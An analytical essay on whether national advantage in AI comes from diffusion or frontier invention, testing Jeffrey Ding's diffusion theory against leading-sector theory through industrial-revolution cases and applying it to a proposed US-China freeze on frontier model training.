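# Diffusion capacity versus frontier innovation as the source of national advantage in AI

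## Inventing AI, spreading AI and what a frontier freeze means

A country's innovation capacity is its ability to produce technology that is new to the world. Its diffusion capacity is its ability to spread new technology through its firms, public bodies and households, wherever that technology was invented. Some economic historians and political scientists hold that diffusion does more than invention to decide which nations rise. Whether this is true of artificial intelligence matters for a proposal from the AI safety debate to halt the training of more capable AI models internationally. The United States has the best models, but if national advantage comes from using AI widely, a halt might preserve little of the American lead, because China could go on putting existing AI into its offices, factories and robots.

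High-speed trains show the difference between inventing a technology and spreading it. Japan opened the first high-speed railway, between Tokyo and Osaka, in 1964. China started about four decades later, at first using largely Japanese and European designs, and now has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined. Japan gets credit for the invention, but China now gets more of whatever economic benefit comes from moving people quickly between cities.

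In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) named high-speed rail and mobile payments as Chinese successes in large-scale deployment, though he thought them exceptions to a weaker record. He objected that analysts who ask which country is ahead tend to count research spending, patents and scientific papers, which measure innovation capacity rather than diffusion capacity. The two often go together, because a pioneer has a head start in using its own invention and outsiders lack the unwritten know-how. But schooling and openness to trade also affect how fast a country adopts technology, and a latecomer sometimes adopts faster than the pioneer. Ding also cites an estimate that 93 percent of total factor productivity growth (output growth that more labour or capital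 does not explain) in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. That estimate is for a whole group of countries, and it need not hold for the United States, which produces so much of the knowledge itself.

Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity is well below its innovation capacity, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, he illustrates the deficit with the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite but did badly at spreading new techniques through its industry.

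His claim applies most strongly to general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most sectors and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Ding told The Wire China that a rough test for identifying one is whether advances in AI are changing cars more than advances in cars are changing AI. If they are, AI is more likely than cars to be a general-purpose technology.

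### Freezing the frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A company trains one by running an enormous computation that sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The company can then offer the model to millions of customers without training it again. A frontier freeze is an agreed halt to training models more capable than a set limit, while existing models stay in use. It depends on separating training from use, which is possible at least on paper. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI could keep doing so, and a factory that had never used AI could start the day after the agreement. Much would depend on the terms, such as whether a country whose models fall short of the limit may train up to it.

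Lock-in occurs when a freeze preserves one country's advantage by removing the ways others could have erased it. A country behind in AI has at least two ways to catch up. It can train models as good as the leader's, or it can get more out of the models it already has. A freeze clearly obstructs catching up by training, at least beyond the limit, but it is much less clear that it obstructs catching up by use.

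*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the question that matters is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It considers a slowdown without Chinese agreement, which is riskier for the American lead than a freeze that binds both sides, but its breakdown of Chinese capabilities is useful in both cases. Some of what Chinese models can do rests on China's own chips, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on these American sources, a halt at the American frontier would slow it too.

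### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are roughly half a year behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had similar overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In 2023 Ding and two co-authors put China "years, not months" behind in language models, an estimate that later evidence has not supported.

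The gap between American and Chinese models shifts from one release to the next. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests and prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies.

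Since then, the pressure has been on Chinese developers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), researchers at DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine months without distillation.

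*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at only around 3 percent. That need not contradict the estimates in months, because it measures a difference in scores rather than dates. When models improve quickly and the tests have a maximum score, a model half a year old can score nearly as well as a new one and still fail at jobs the new one can do. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

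The United States and China also have different goals for AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want AI used in manufacturing, health care, schools and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do practically any mental work a person can. The AI Plus programme of August 2025 is their main way of spreading AI to these sectors. American companies have bet on frontier AI. Four of them planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned about $53 billion over three years. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same split between large American hopes for frontier AI and narrower Chinese investments in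 factories and consumer products.

Chinese companies compete on cheap models and wide adoption partly because they are short of advanced chips and capital. The Chinese government's emphasis on diffusion also doesn't mean that the country has achieved it. American firms are adopting AI too, some of them using Chinese open-weight models.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a freeze would do little for the American lead has four premises.

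1. A country's advantage from a general-purpose technology comes mainly from diffusion.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. China is better than the United States at spreading AI through its economy, or is becoming so, above all in industry.
4. A frontier freeze stops the training of more capable models and leaves diffusion running.

Therefore a freeze locks in little of the American lead.

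The conclusion depends on each premise. If the first is false and the best model is itself the prize, the country that holds it when the freeze begins keeps the prize. If only the third is false, diffusion would still decide the matter, but the United States would be at least as good at it, and a freeze might even improve the American position. People could also draw different policy lessons from the conclusion. An American official who cares most about staying ahead of China could take it as a reason to refuse a freeze, while a negotiator could take it as a reason to think that Beijing might accept one, since China would be giving up less than it seems.

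Ding is the main source for the first premise. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, in a passage that also appears in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy*, that which country first introduces a major innovation matters less than which countries adopt and spread it. His claim rests on a theory about skills and institutions. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, another proponent granted that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories but maintained that diffusion, rather than model performance or AGI, is the end game.

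Others think frontier capability decides the contest. A JPMorganChase report describes the American bet as the belief that this capability becomes an "unassailable strategic advantage", and the Chinese bet as the belief that adoption and scale will matter more. Anyone who makes the American bet rejects premise 1, at least for AI. An older school of thought also rejects it, holding that nations rise by dominating a leading sector early, meaning a new, fast-growing industry that is supposed to lift the whole economy.

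Premise 2 has critics on opposite sides. Some think AI will be less than a general-purpose technology, useful in a few trades and disappointing in the rest. Others think it will be more than one. If AI systems come to do the work of scientists and engineers, including improving AI, then electricity is a poor guide, and the country that gets there first might get far ahead before others have finished adopting the previous version. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, doubts that there is such a finish line. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he says that no switch will flip when AGI arrives and that the power lies in diffusion.

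Ding himself is the best-known critic of premise 3. He accepts that diffusion matters most for long-run growth and that AI is a general-purpose technology, but finds that China is bad at diffusion. He makes the general case in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) and extends it to AI in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, citing China's limited adoption of earlier digital technologies and regulatory obstacles. A defender of the argument can use his theory but has to show that China has changed since he took his measurements, or that AI is spreading there in a way that earlier software did not. The host of Sinica, a podcast on China, put that possibility to him in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, citing the country's technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source.

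The remaining premise, premise 4, is not quite a matter of definition. A critic can argue that diffusion depends on new models, because businesses that found last year's system too unreliable adopt this year's. A freeze would then leave those businesses waiting and slow the spread of AI, perhaps more in one country than in the other. On the other hand, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a freeze meant to cover existing models could not be applied to many of them.

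### Three meanings of advantage

People who argue about the American lead mentioned in the conclusion often mean different things by it. One meaning is faster economic growth over decades. Ding uses the term in this sense, since his testimony concerns the ability of states to exploit technological change and so sustain higher growth rates than their rivals. An economy that grows just one percentage point a year faster than a rival that starts at the same size will be about a third larger after thirty years.

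Ding allows that innovation may rightly take priority over diffusion when it comes to military power. A state that can find flaws in an enemy's computer systems before the enemy does gains an advantage even if the model it uses has not spread through its economy. The lag behind the frontier may also be shorter in this field. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's abilities in cyberattack and defence similar to those of an Anthropic model released only four months earlier, while it put the lag in overall capabilities at six months. Militaries have diffusion problems too, however. Ding points out that a military may be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches.

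A country can also gain an advantage by controlling what others depend on. Edelman's example is 5G, the mobile network standard. He says the United States rolled 5G out widely, but its security officials still despaired because the country relied on foreign hardware and so lacked control. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, he heard a similar worry from Europeans about American AI, that Washington could cut off a company that relies on a closed American model. Open-weight models give their makers less control, since a user who has the parameters can keep running them. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. China may still gain influence abroad by supplying open models and the chips and cloud services that run them, but a theory of domestic growth does not measure the value of that influence.

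## Two theories of how new technology makes a nation powerful

Premise 1, that a country's advantage from a general-purpose technology comes mainly from diffusion, is one side of a dispute among scholars of international relations. Both sides think new technology helps decide which great powers rise, because a country whose productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades can spend more on everything, including weapons and influence abroad. They disagree about how a technology produces the faster growth. According to the older account, leading-sector theory, the gains go to the country that first dominates a new industry. Jeffrey Ding developed his diffusion theory as a rival account. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had started by searching past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and had found evidence for a very different explanation from the standard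 one.

### Leading sectors

Leading-sector theory grew out of a model of trade in ordinary goods. *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (Vernon, 1966) divides a product's life into three stages: new, maturing and standardised. A company invents the product and sells it at home, where it has no competitors and can charge a high price. Once the home market is full, the company exports. Foreign companies then learn to make the product, production becomes routine and moves abroad, and the inventor loses its monopoly profits.

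The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied this cycle to whole economies. In his account, a cluster of inventions creates a new industry in one country, which for a while supplies most of the world and earns monopoly profits. The industry grows much faster than the rest of the economy and spurs growth in other industries, until the country is the most productive in the world. Then rivals copy the industry, the profits shrink, and the country keeps its lead only if it also dominates the next new industry. The classic list of leading sectors, by the economist W. W. Rostow, runs from cotton textiles through railways, iron, steel, chemicals and electricity to cars.

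In the most ambitious version, Modelski and Thompson (1996) argue in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* that surges of innovation, which they connect with global wars, determine which country leads the world. Thompson's outline of the theory, *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, links leadership to Kondratieff waves, long swings in the world economy that supposedly last forty to sixty years. Modelski and Thompson have an extreme kind of success in mind, in which one economy dominates a new industry outright while that industry is growing fast and takes most of the immediate profits, though they accept that the benefits spread more widely in the long run.

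Ding treats leading-sector theory as the conventional wisdom, and politicians often talk this way. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The theory's academic standing is less secure. Thompson concedes in his outline that scholars of world politics have not widely accepted the assumptions his research programme starts from. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) quotes Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, who once wrote that great powers had historically become dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors. But in a 2025 review of Ding's book by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner agreed that the field had paid leading sectors too much attention, though he had many other criticisms of the book.

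### Diffusion

Ding's theory also begins with a technical breakthrough, but it mostly concerns what happens afterwards, such as why electricity took about fifty years to transform American manufacturing. The first dynamo practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, and the big productivity boost from electricity came in the 1920s.

A nineteenth-century factory typically had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else saved very little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of placing them where the shafts ran. This required a redesigned plant and workers who understood the new equipment. It also required cheap power from a central station, which depended on steam turbines and electric utilities.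 Other industries had to find their own uses for electricity, with their own inventions and mistakes.

Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that revolutionary advances have often taken four or five decades to have the effects people expected. The gains come from many industries, and the country that makes the necessary changes most widely benefits most, even if another country invented the technology.

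A small improvement across many industries can raise national productivity more than a large improvement in one. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth. In one hypothetical economy, a new industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy and improves by 10 percent a year contributes 0.3 percentage points. In another, a technology that adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth in industries making up 80 percent of the economy contributes 0.8. If the two economies start level and the half-point difference lasts thirty years, the second ends up about 16 percent more productive than the first.

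A defender of leading-sector theory could fairly reply that a spectacular industry doesn't stay at 3 percent, and that its customers become more productive too. But customers becoming more productive by using a new technology is an example of diffusion, so the second point supports much of Ding's argument.

Ding's theory assumes that rivals can get the technology fairly early. If one country could keep a general-purpose technology to itself for decades, the others would have nothing to spread, and invention would decide which country gained the advantage. Ding argues that rivals usually can get it, because companies in advanced economies quickly copy or license each other's inventions. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. In the review by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence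 on foreign platforms and standards can hold a country back, and when a dominant power will let its technology go abroad. China's lag of some months in AI is short by the standards of Ding's theory, though it would probably be longer without American models and chips.

### How the two theories differ

Ding compares the theories on when the gains come, where a country's edge lies and how many industries grow. The answers imply different institutions.

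| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When most gains come | Early, before rivals have copied the industry | Late, after decades of changes among users |
| Where the edge lies | Inventing first and holding a monopoly | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| How many industries grow | A few new ones | Many, including old ones |
| Institutions that help most | Basic research and highly trained specialists | Broad engineering education, with close links between universities and industry |

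The two theories disagree most sharply about timing. Leading-sector theorists think an industry stops giving any country a special advantage once it becomes routine around the world. Ding thinks the larger advantage arises at that stage, because routine use in ordinary firms raises a country's productivity, and some countries achieve much more of it than others. The Foundation for American Innovation compares the leading-sector view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

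The theories also cover different technologies, though electricity counts under both. Cotton textiles and cars were among the largest industries of their day, which makes them leading sectors, but Ding does not think they were general-purpose technologies. He considers machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, a general-purpose technology but not a leading sector. They were neither a new industry in the mid-nineteenth century nor close to the largest in any major economy, but Ding gives them a central place because manufacturers of so many products used them.

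The two theories focus on different people even when they cover the same technology. Germany made about 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914. In leading-sector accounts, this dominance came from its research and highly skilled chemists. Ding focuses more on chemical engineers, who brought chemical processes into other industries. The United States was the first country to establish chemical engineering as a discipline.

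### Skill infrastructure

Ding argues that some countries spread technology better than others mainly because of their skill infrastructure, the schools, training systems and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. In his ChinaTalk interview he contrasts James Watt, the heroic inventor in the story of the steam engine, with Britain's machinists and early mechanical engineers, who were on average more technically literate than their counterparts elsewhere. Many countries can produce or import a few brilliant inventors, but it is harder to produce enough competent people for every mill and workshop.

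Engineers help a general-purpose technology work in industries that its inventors know little about. Makers of electric motors and owners of textile mills don't know each other's business, but an electrical engineer employed at a mill can fit the motors to its work and tell the manufacturer what is wrong with them. A discipline such as electrical engineering also turns the lessons of one factory into courses and textbooks, so the next factory doesn't have to learn everything again. Industry standards bodies also help carry knowledge between inventors and users, but they too need trained staff, which is one of Ding's reasons for concentrating on skills.

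The form of the training has changed a great deal. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding mentions the night lectures of the mechanics' institutes during the first industrial revolution and the computer science degrees of the third. He thinks the training's function is still to broaden the relevant engineering knowledge and make it systematic.

This part of the theory seems less secure than the claim about diffusion itself. Teddy Collins, formerly of the AI company DeepMind and the White House, suggested in the ChinaTalk interview that a country must also be willing to redesign workplaces and pay for new infrastructure, which is different from having skilled people. Ding accepted this distinction. He said reorganisation and vested interests matter too, and that some people think latecomers have an advantage because they have fewer old institutions in the way. But such things are hard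 to measure, and he prefers factors that cut across industries, such as the average level of engineering talent. That is a sensible way to choose what to study, but it doesn't establish that skills matter more than the factors he leaves aside.

A harder objection, from Wei and Solingen, is that Ding needs to specify in advance which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective. Otherwise, anyone could look at a country where a technology spread and declare that its schools were the right kind. Ding admits that he does not do this. He suggests that decentralised systems might respond faster when a technology creates demand for new skills. He also suggests that the politics are difficult because diffusion benefits scattered groups, whereas support for a single industry benefits a more concentrated group. He offers both ideas as subjects for further research.

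The claim about diffusion can also be true when the claim about skills is false. If a technology were so easy to use that firms needed few specialists to apply it, wide adoption could still determine which country gained most, but a large supply of engineers would no longer explain which country adopted it most widely.

### Starting early and using a lot

People who call a country good or bad at diffusion often confuse adoption lag, which is how long the country takes to start using a technology, with intensity of use, which is how heavily it uses the technology afterwards. A country can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

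The continuous casting of steel shows that the date a country first uses a technology can be a poor guide to how widely it adopts it. Steelmakers traditionally poured molten steel into moulds, let it set into ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into shape. In continuous casting, the steel solidifies into a long strand as it moves through the machine, which saves energy and wastes less metal. The Soviet Union began using the process about five years before Japan, but in 1980 Japan cast 59 percent of its steel this way, more than five times the Soviet share of 10.7 percent.

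Continuous casting belongs to one industry, so it illustrates the measurements but doesn't test Ding's theory. Electric trams come closer to testing it, because they were one use of electricity, a general-purpose technology. The leading industrial countries all opened their first electric tram lines between 1887 and 1896, but in 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of them as Germany, which had the second most. The American population was larger than Germany's, but far less than ten times as large.

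In Ding's theory, intensity is usually the more important of the two, since a technology that a country adopts early but hardly uses can't do much for national productivity. Intensity is also harder to observe. A survey can count the firms that use AI, but it may count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around the technology. Victor Seow, a historian who took part in the review by Drezner and colleagues, asks who defines successful uptake and by whose metrics. He warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy and prone to overstatement.

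### What the theory leaves out

Ding does not think that diffusion explains everything about national power, and he told ECIPE that his book was not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. In the early electrical industry, innovation capacity also helped diffusion capacity. Countries with leading firms found it easier to adopt electric power on a large scale, because engineers who learned on the job in those firms exchanged knowledge with university laboratories. A country that gave up on invention to concentrate on diffusion might therefore weaken its capacity for diffusion too.

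Ding's theory largely excludes prestige, as it does military power and control over supply chains. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) cited prestige as a case where putting innovation first may be right. A country that lands a probe on the Moon wins admiration whether or not anyone at home uses the technology.

David Kang, another reviewer, argues that China, with about four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the United States. Ding replies that power depends on a combination of size and efficiency, because a populous state has to spend much of its income on welfare and domestic security. He adds that China's total output is only around 65 percent of America's. But size still contributes to power under Ding's definition, and his theory explains only productivity. China could therefore become more powerful by closing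 just part of the productivity gap.

Drezner mainly complains that the theory works only in hindsight. If nobody can tell which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, the theory is of little use to a government choosing what to support. Ding answers that researchers have made some progress on identifying them. Sergio Petralia, for example, takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many different classes of technology they fall into. Drezner also points out that, because of the long delay, power transitions would begin decades before anyone saw them, which is further ahead than politicians have reason to look. Ding responds, roughly, that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers and that acting on the answer is up to policymakers. That seems logically right to me, since a theory can be true even if it is inconvenient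 for governments.

### A country that invents well and uses little

A country could lead in inventing a general-purpose technology but make little use of it, while a rival invents less but uses the technology everywhere.

If leading-sector theory is right, the country that invents a technology should pull ahead. Its new industry supplies the world, its economy grows faster within years, and it keeps the monopoly profits. The rival country is mainly a customer, so its heavy use of the technology adds to the inventing country's sales. The rival starts to catch up only when its own companies learn to make the product.

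If Ding is right, the inventor may still have a booming export industry and some of the world's richest companies, but the rest of its economy improves slowly. The rival pays for foreign technology and benefits more from it. After a few decades, the rival's productivity is growing faster, with gains across many industries, and if the difference lasts long enough, the rival overtakes the inventor. Ding thinks Japan was in the inventor's position in the 1980s, when it led in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components while the United States used computers more widely.

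The two theories are hard to tell apart for the first several years, because under both the inventor's new industry can boom. High revenues at American AI companies are therefore only weak evidence against Ding's theory. Better evidence would be where productivity grows once the technology is in common use.

The theories also have different implications for a freeze. In the leading-sector theory, monopoly profits last until rivals imitate the product, so a freeze that blocked imitation would prolong those profits, but it would also keep the leader from developing its next innovation. In Ding's theory, blocking imitation at the frontier matters much less once both countries have a version of the technology good enough to spread. His theory does not specify how good that version must be, and because AI improves so quickly, the threshold may change from year to year.

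## What the industrial revolutions and the Soviet case show

Ding tests premise 1 mainly on three industrial revolutions. His doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), which preceded his book, compares how well diffusion theory and leading-sector theory explain Britain's rise, the American and German challenge to Britain, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States. His later work on diffusion deficits adds the Soviet Union.

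Ding chose periods that should favour leading-sector theory, which he disputes. Cotton textiles, German chemicals and Japanese electronics are standard examples of new industries that one country dominated, so few cases should suit the theory better. If it can't explain these episodes, that counts heavily against it, but doesn't necessarily support Ding's own theory, because some other explanation could be right. He therefore also considers whether military threats pushed some governments to work harder at technology, and whether some countries' forms of capitalism made them better at it.

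He compares each revolution with what the two theories imply about the timing, source and breadth of growth. He told ECIPE that he was asking how technology drove Britain's rise, assuming that it did. The cases can't show whether technology mattered more than coal, empire or political institutions.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

In the leading-sector account, cotton was the source of Britain's rise. The spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines of the 1760s that spun many threads at once, made British yarn cheap. Exports grew rapidly, and the industry's growth spurred growth in the rest of the economy.

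Ding disputes both the timing and the size of this effect. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, he argues that industrial output and total factor productivity did not start to rise steeply until decades after these inventions. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, also reports his claim that textiles accounted for only a small portion of the later growth in productivity, industrial output and income per person.

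Ding gives more of the credit to iron. As iron became cheaper, British mechanics used it to build sturdier and more precise machines for many trades, and factories replaced workshops. According to Drezner's summary of the book in a review with colleagues, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

The choice of iron is a little surprising, since the steam engine is the usual example of a general-purpose technology from this period. But steam power spread too slowly to explain much of Britain's growth before 1840. Ding's thesis considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates, and Drezner's complaint about hindsight is strongest here. A theorist who can choose among three technologies after the event has a good chance of finding one that spread at the right time. Ding replies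 that researchers can now identify general-purpose technologies from patents, but this helps more with recent technologies than with ironworking in 1780. Leading-sector theorists have the same problem, however, and Ding's thesis finds that their lists of leading sectors conflict.

A more damaging objection comes from economists who think cotton mattered a great deal. In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) modeled a world economy with three regions (Britain, North America and everywhere else) and estimated what would have happened if Britain had been almost unable to trade. The loss would have been less than 4 percent of British welfare in the 1760s, but more than 27 percent by the 1850s. Income per person, which actually rose by 45 percent between those dates, would have risen by only 5 percent.

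Without foreign customers, the British cotton industry of the 1850s would have been almost three-fifths smaller, which alone would have lowered annual productivity growth by 0.11 percentage points. Total productivity growth was only about 0.4 percent a year. If three-fifths of the industry contributed 0.11 points, the whole industry contributed nearly 0.2, a little under half of the total. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that textiles accounted for only a small part of the growth.

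The model doesn't support leading-sector theory either. Clark and colleagues note that Britain passed on a substantial share of its productivity gains to foreigners through cheaper manufactures. A country that dominates an industry but has to keep cutting its prices isn't earning the lasting monopoly profits the theory describes.

Access to markets also depended on military power. Britain defeated France in 1815 after more than a century of struggle, and afterwards could trade almost anywhere. Losing trade with North America in the 1850s would have reduced Britain's welfare by less than 4 percent, since Egypt, India and Brazil also grew cotton. Losing trade with the rest of the world would have reduced it by more than 10 percent, mainly because British mills needed the customers. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014),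 a fuller paper by the same economists, again finds that trade had a small effect in the 1760s and a very large one in the 1850s. Britain's rise therefore seems to have involved a dominant industry, broad mechanisation and a navy, and their effects are difficult to separate.

### The United States, 1870 to 1914

The second industrial revolution is a better test because different countries did well at different things. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific of the new industries, but the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding thinks the main reason was the spread of machine tools.

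In older workshops, a skilled fitter filed each metal part until it matched its neighbours, so a part from one rifle would not necessarily fit another of the same model. If machine tools cut parts accurately enough to be interchangeable, a less skilled worker can assemble the product quickly. American gunmakers were early users of this method, which then spread to makers of sewing machines, typewriters, bicycles and eventually cars.

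The historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose work Ding draws on, explained why machine tools could spread across so many industries. Products with very different uses often require the same few operations, such as drilling, milling and grinding. A toolmaker who had worked out how to cut a hard steel part for a sewing machine could sell the solution to a bicycle factory. Each new customer also brought new problems, and solving them improved the tools for everyone else.

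Ding supports this with several figures. In 1907 American industry was more than twice as machine-intensive as British or German industry, which roughly means that each worker had more than twice as much machinery. The number of American engineering schools grew from six in 1862 to 126 in 1917. The "great inventions", including electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine, accounted for only 29 percent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909.

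The 29 percent is good evidence against quick gains from the new industries. It is weaker evidence for the role of machine tools, because the other 71 percent could have come from many sources. Electricity is also one of Ding's own general-purpose technologies, and its largest effects came after 1914. The low figure fits his view that such technologies take decades to produce large gains, but it also means electricity explains little of why the United States had already pulled ahead.

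A more serious objection from economic historians is that American factories were far more productive than British ones long before 1870. Broadberry and Irwin (2004), in *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom*, estimate output per worker in the main sectors of both economies. In the table, British output per worker is 100, so a figure of 200 means an American worker produced twice as much.

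| American output per worker (Britain = 100) | 1840 | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 202 |
| Services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 119 |
| Agriculture | 78 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 125 |

Between 1870 and 1910, American output per worker relative to Britain's rose by about 11 percent in manufacturing, compared with 33 percent in the whole economy. Manufacturing employed only 22 percent of American workers even in 1910, so its growing lead can account for only a small part of the economy-wide gain. If machine tools had driven America's overtaking of Britain, American manufacturing should have pulled further ahead.

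Most of the change came from services and from the decline of farming. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 48 percent in 1869 to 30 percent in 1909. Farm workers produced much less than the average American worker (about $168 a year against $286 in 1849), so national productivity rose when people left farming for other jobs. An earlier study, *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry, 1998), finds that Germany also overtook Britain largely by moving people out of agriculture and improving its services.

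The long-run stability in manufacturing also appears outside the years Ding chose. In *Manufacturing and the Convergence Hypothesis*, Broadberry finds that the relative productivity of Britain, Germany and the United States changed much less over time in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole. He links the large American lead to a choice of technology, not simply to capital per worker.

That choice also matters for Ding's figure on machine intensity. Broadberry and Irwin describe an old explanation for it. The United States had plenty of natural resources but few skilled craftsmen, so its manufacturers used machines to replace skilled labour and made standardised goods. British manufacturers had plenty of craftsmen and few resources, so they kept making goods to order by more flexible methods. On this account, American factories had more machinery partly because the country was short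 of one kind of skill, which is a difficulty for a theory that stresses skills.

Ding could reply that mass production replaces craftsmen but needs more engineers to design the machines and lay out the factories. That seems plausible, and it would explain why engineering schools multiplied while craft skills became less important. He could also say that many of the people who left farming found work in factories that were already twice as productive as Britain's. Machine tools may have helped American industry absorb these workers without losing its lead, but this is a different claim from saying that better diffusion widened the lead.

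The improvement in services gives more support to the general idea of diffusion. Broadberry, in *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000*, describes it as the "industrialisation" of services, in which companies began to serve large numbers of customers in a standard way at a low profit on each sale. Railways did it first, followed by steamship lines, city trams, telegraphs and telephones. In transport and utilities, American output per worker rose from 88 percent of the British level in 1870 to 191 percent in 1910. Shops changed less, because customers would accept only limited standardisation. Britain was still ahead in 1910 in banking and finance, which depended on trust and personal knowledge.

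The spread of a method from the railways to telephone companies and department stores is a case of diffusion. Part of this was the diffusion of electricity, which powered trams, telegraphs and telephones. However, managers often spread these methods, so American mechanical engineers were not solely responsible. The American case therefore supports the claim that broad adoption matters more than dominance of a new industry, but it casts doubt on Ding's account of which technology spread and whose skills spread it.

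Economic historians even dispute whether the United States overtook Britain in this period. Broadberry and Irwin wrote partly in response to Leandro Prados de la Escosura, who put American income per person ahead of Britain's as early as 1820, and to Marianne Ward and John Devereux, who had it ahead in 1872. If they are right, there was no overtaking between 1870 and 1914 for either theory to explain. Broadberry and Irwin answer that a much smaller share of people worked in the United States than in Britain, because the American population was younger. American income per person could then have been higher only if American workers had been far more productive than British ones, and Broadberry and Irwin see no evidence that they were.

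The same fact about age complicates the later American gain. Between 1870 and 1910, American income per person rose from 68 to 113 percent of Britain's. About two-fifths of this gain came from a rise in the share of Americans who worked. The rest came from productivity, which is the only part Ding's theory concerns.

Wei and Solingen's objection that Ding infers which institutions work from where technology spread also applies to the growth of engineering schools. Someone judging in 1870 might well have picked Germany as the country best equipped to spread technology, since it had excellent technical colleges and research universities. American industry may also have created the demand for engineering schools, which would make their number partly a result of diffusion.

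### Japan, 1960 to 2000

In the 1980s, when Japan led in electronics, many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding's thesis shows that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's from 1960 to 1990. Japan then stopped catching up. Its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent a year from 1991 to 2000.

Ding blames Japan's narrower use of computers, and his thesis shows that the American lead in computerisation grew in the 1990s. The United States also had a much broader supply of computer scientists and software engineers to adapt computers for banks, shops and hospitals. In Seow's summary, computers did not transform Japanese services deeply enough to raise productivity at scale.

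Wei and Solingen find Japan's case especially useful. When a country both dominates a new industry and uses its products widely, it is hard to tell which made the country rich. Japan dominated a new industry without using its products widely, and the rise that leading-sector theory predicts did not happen.

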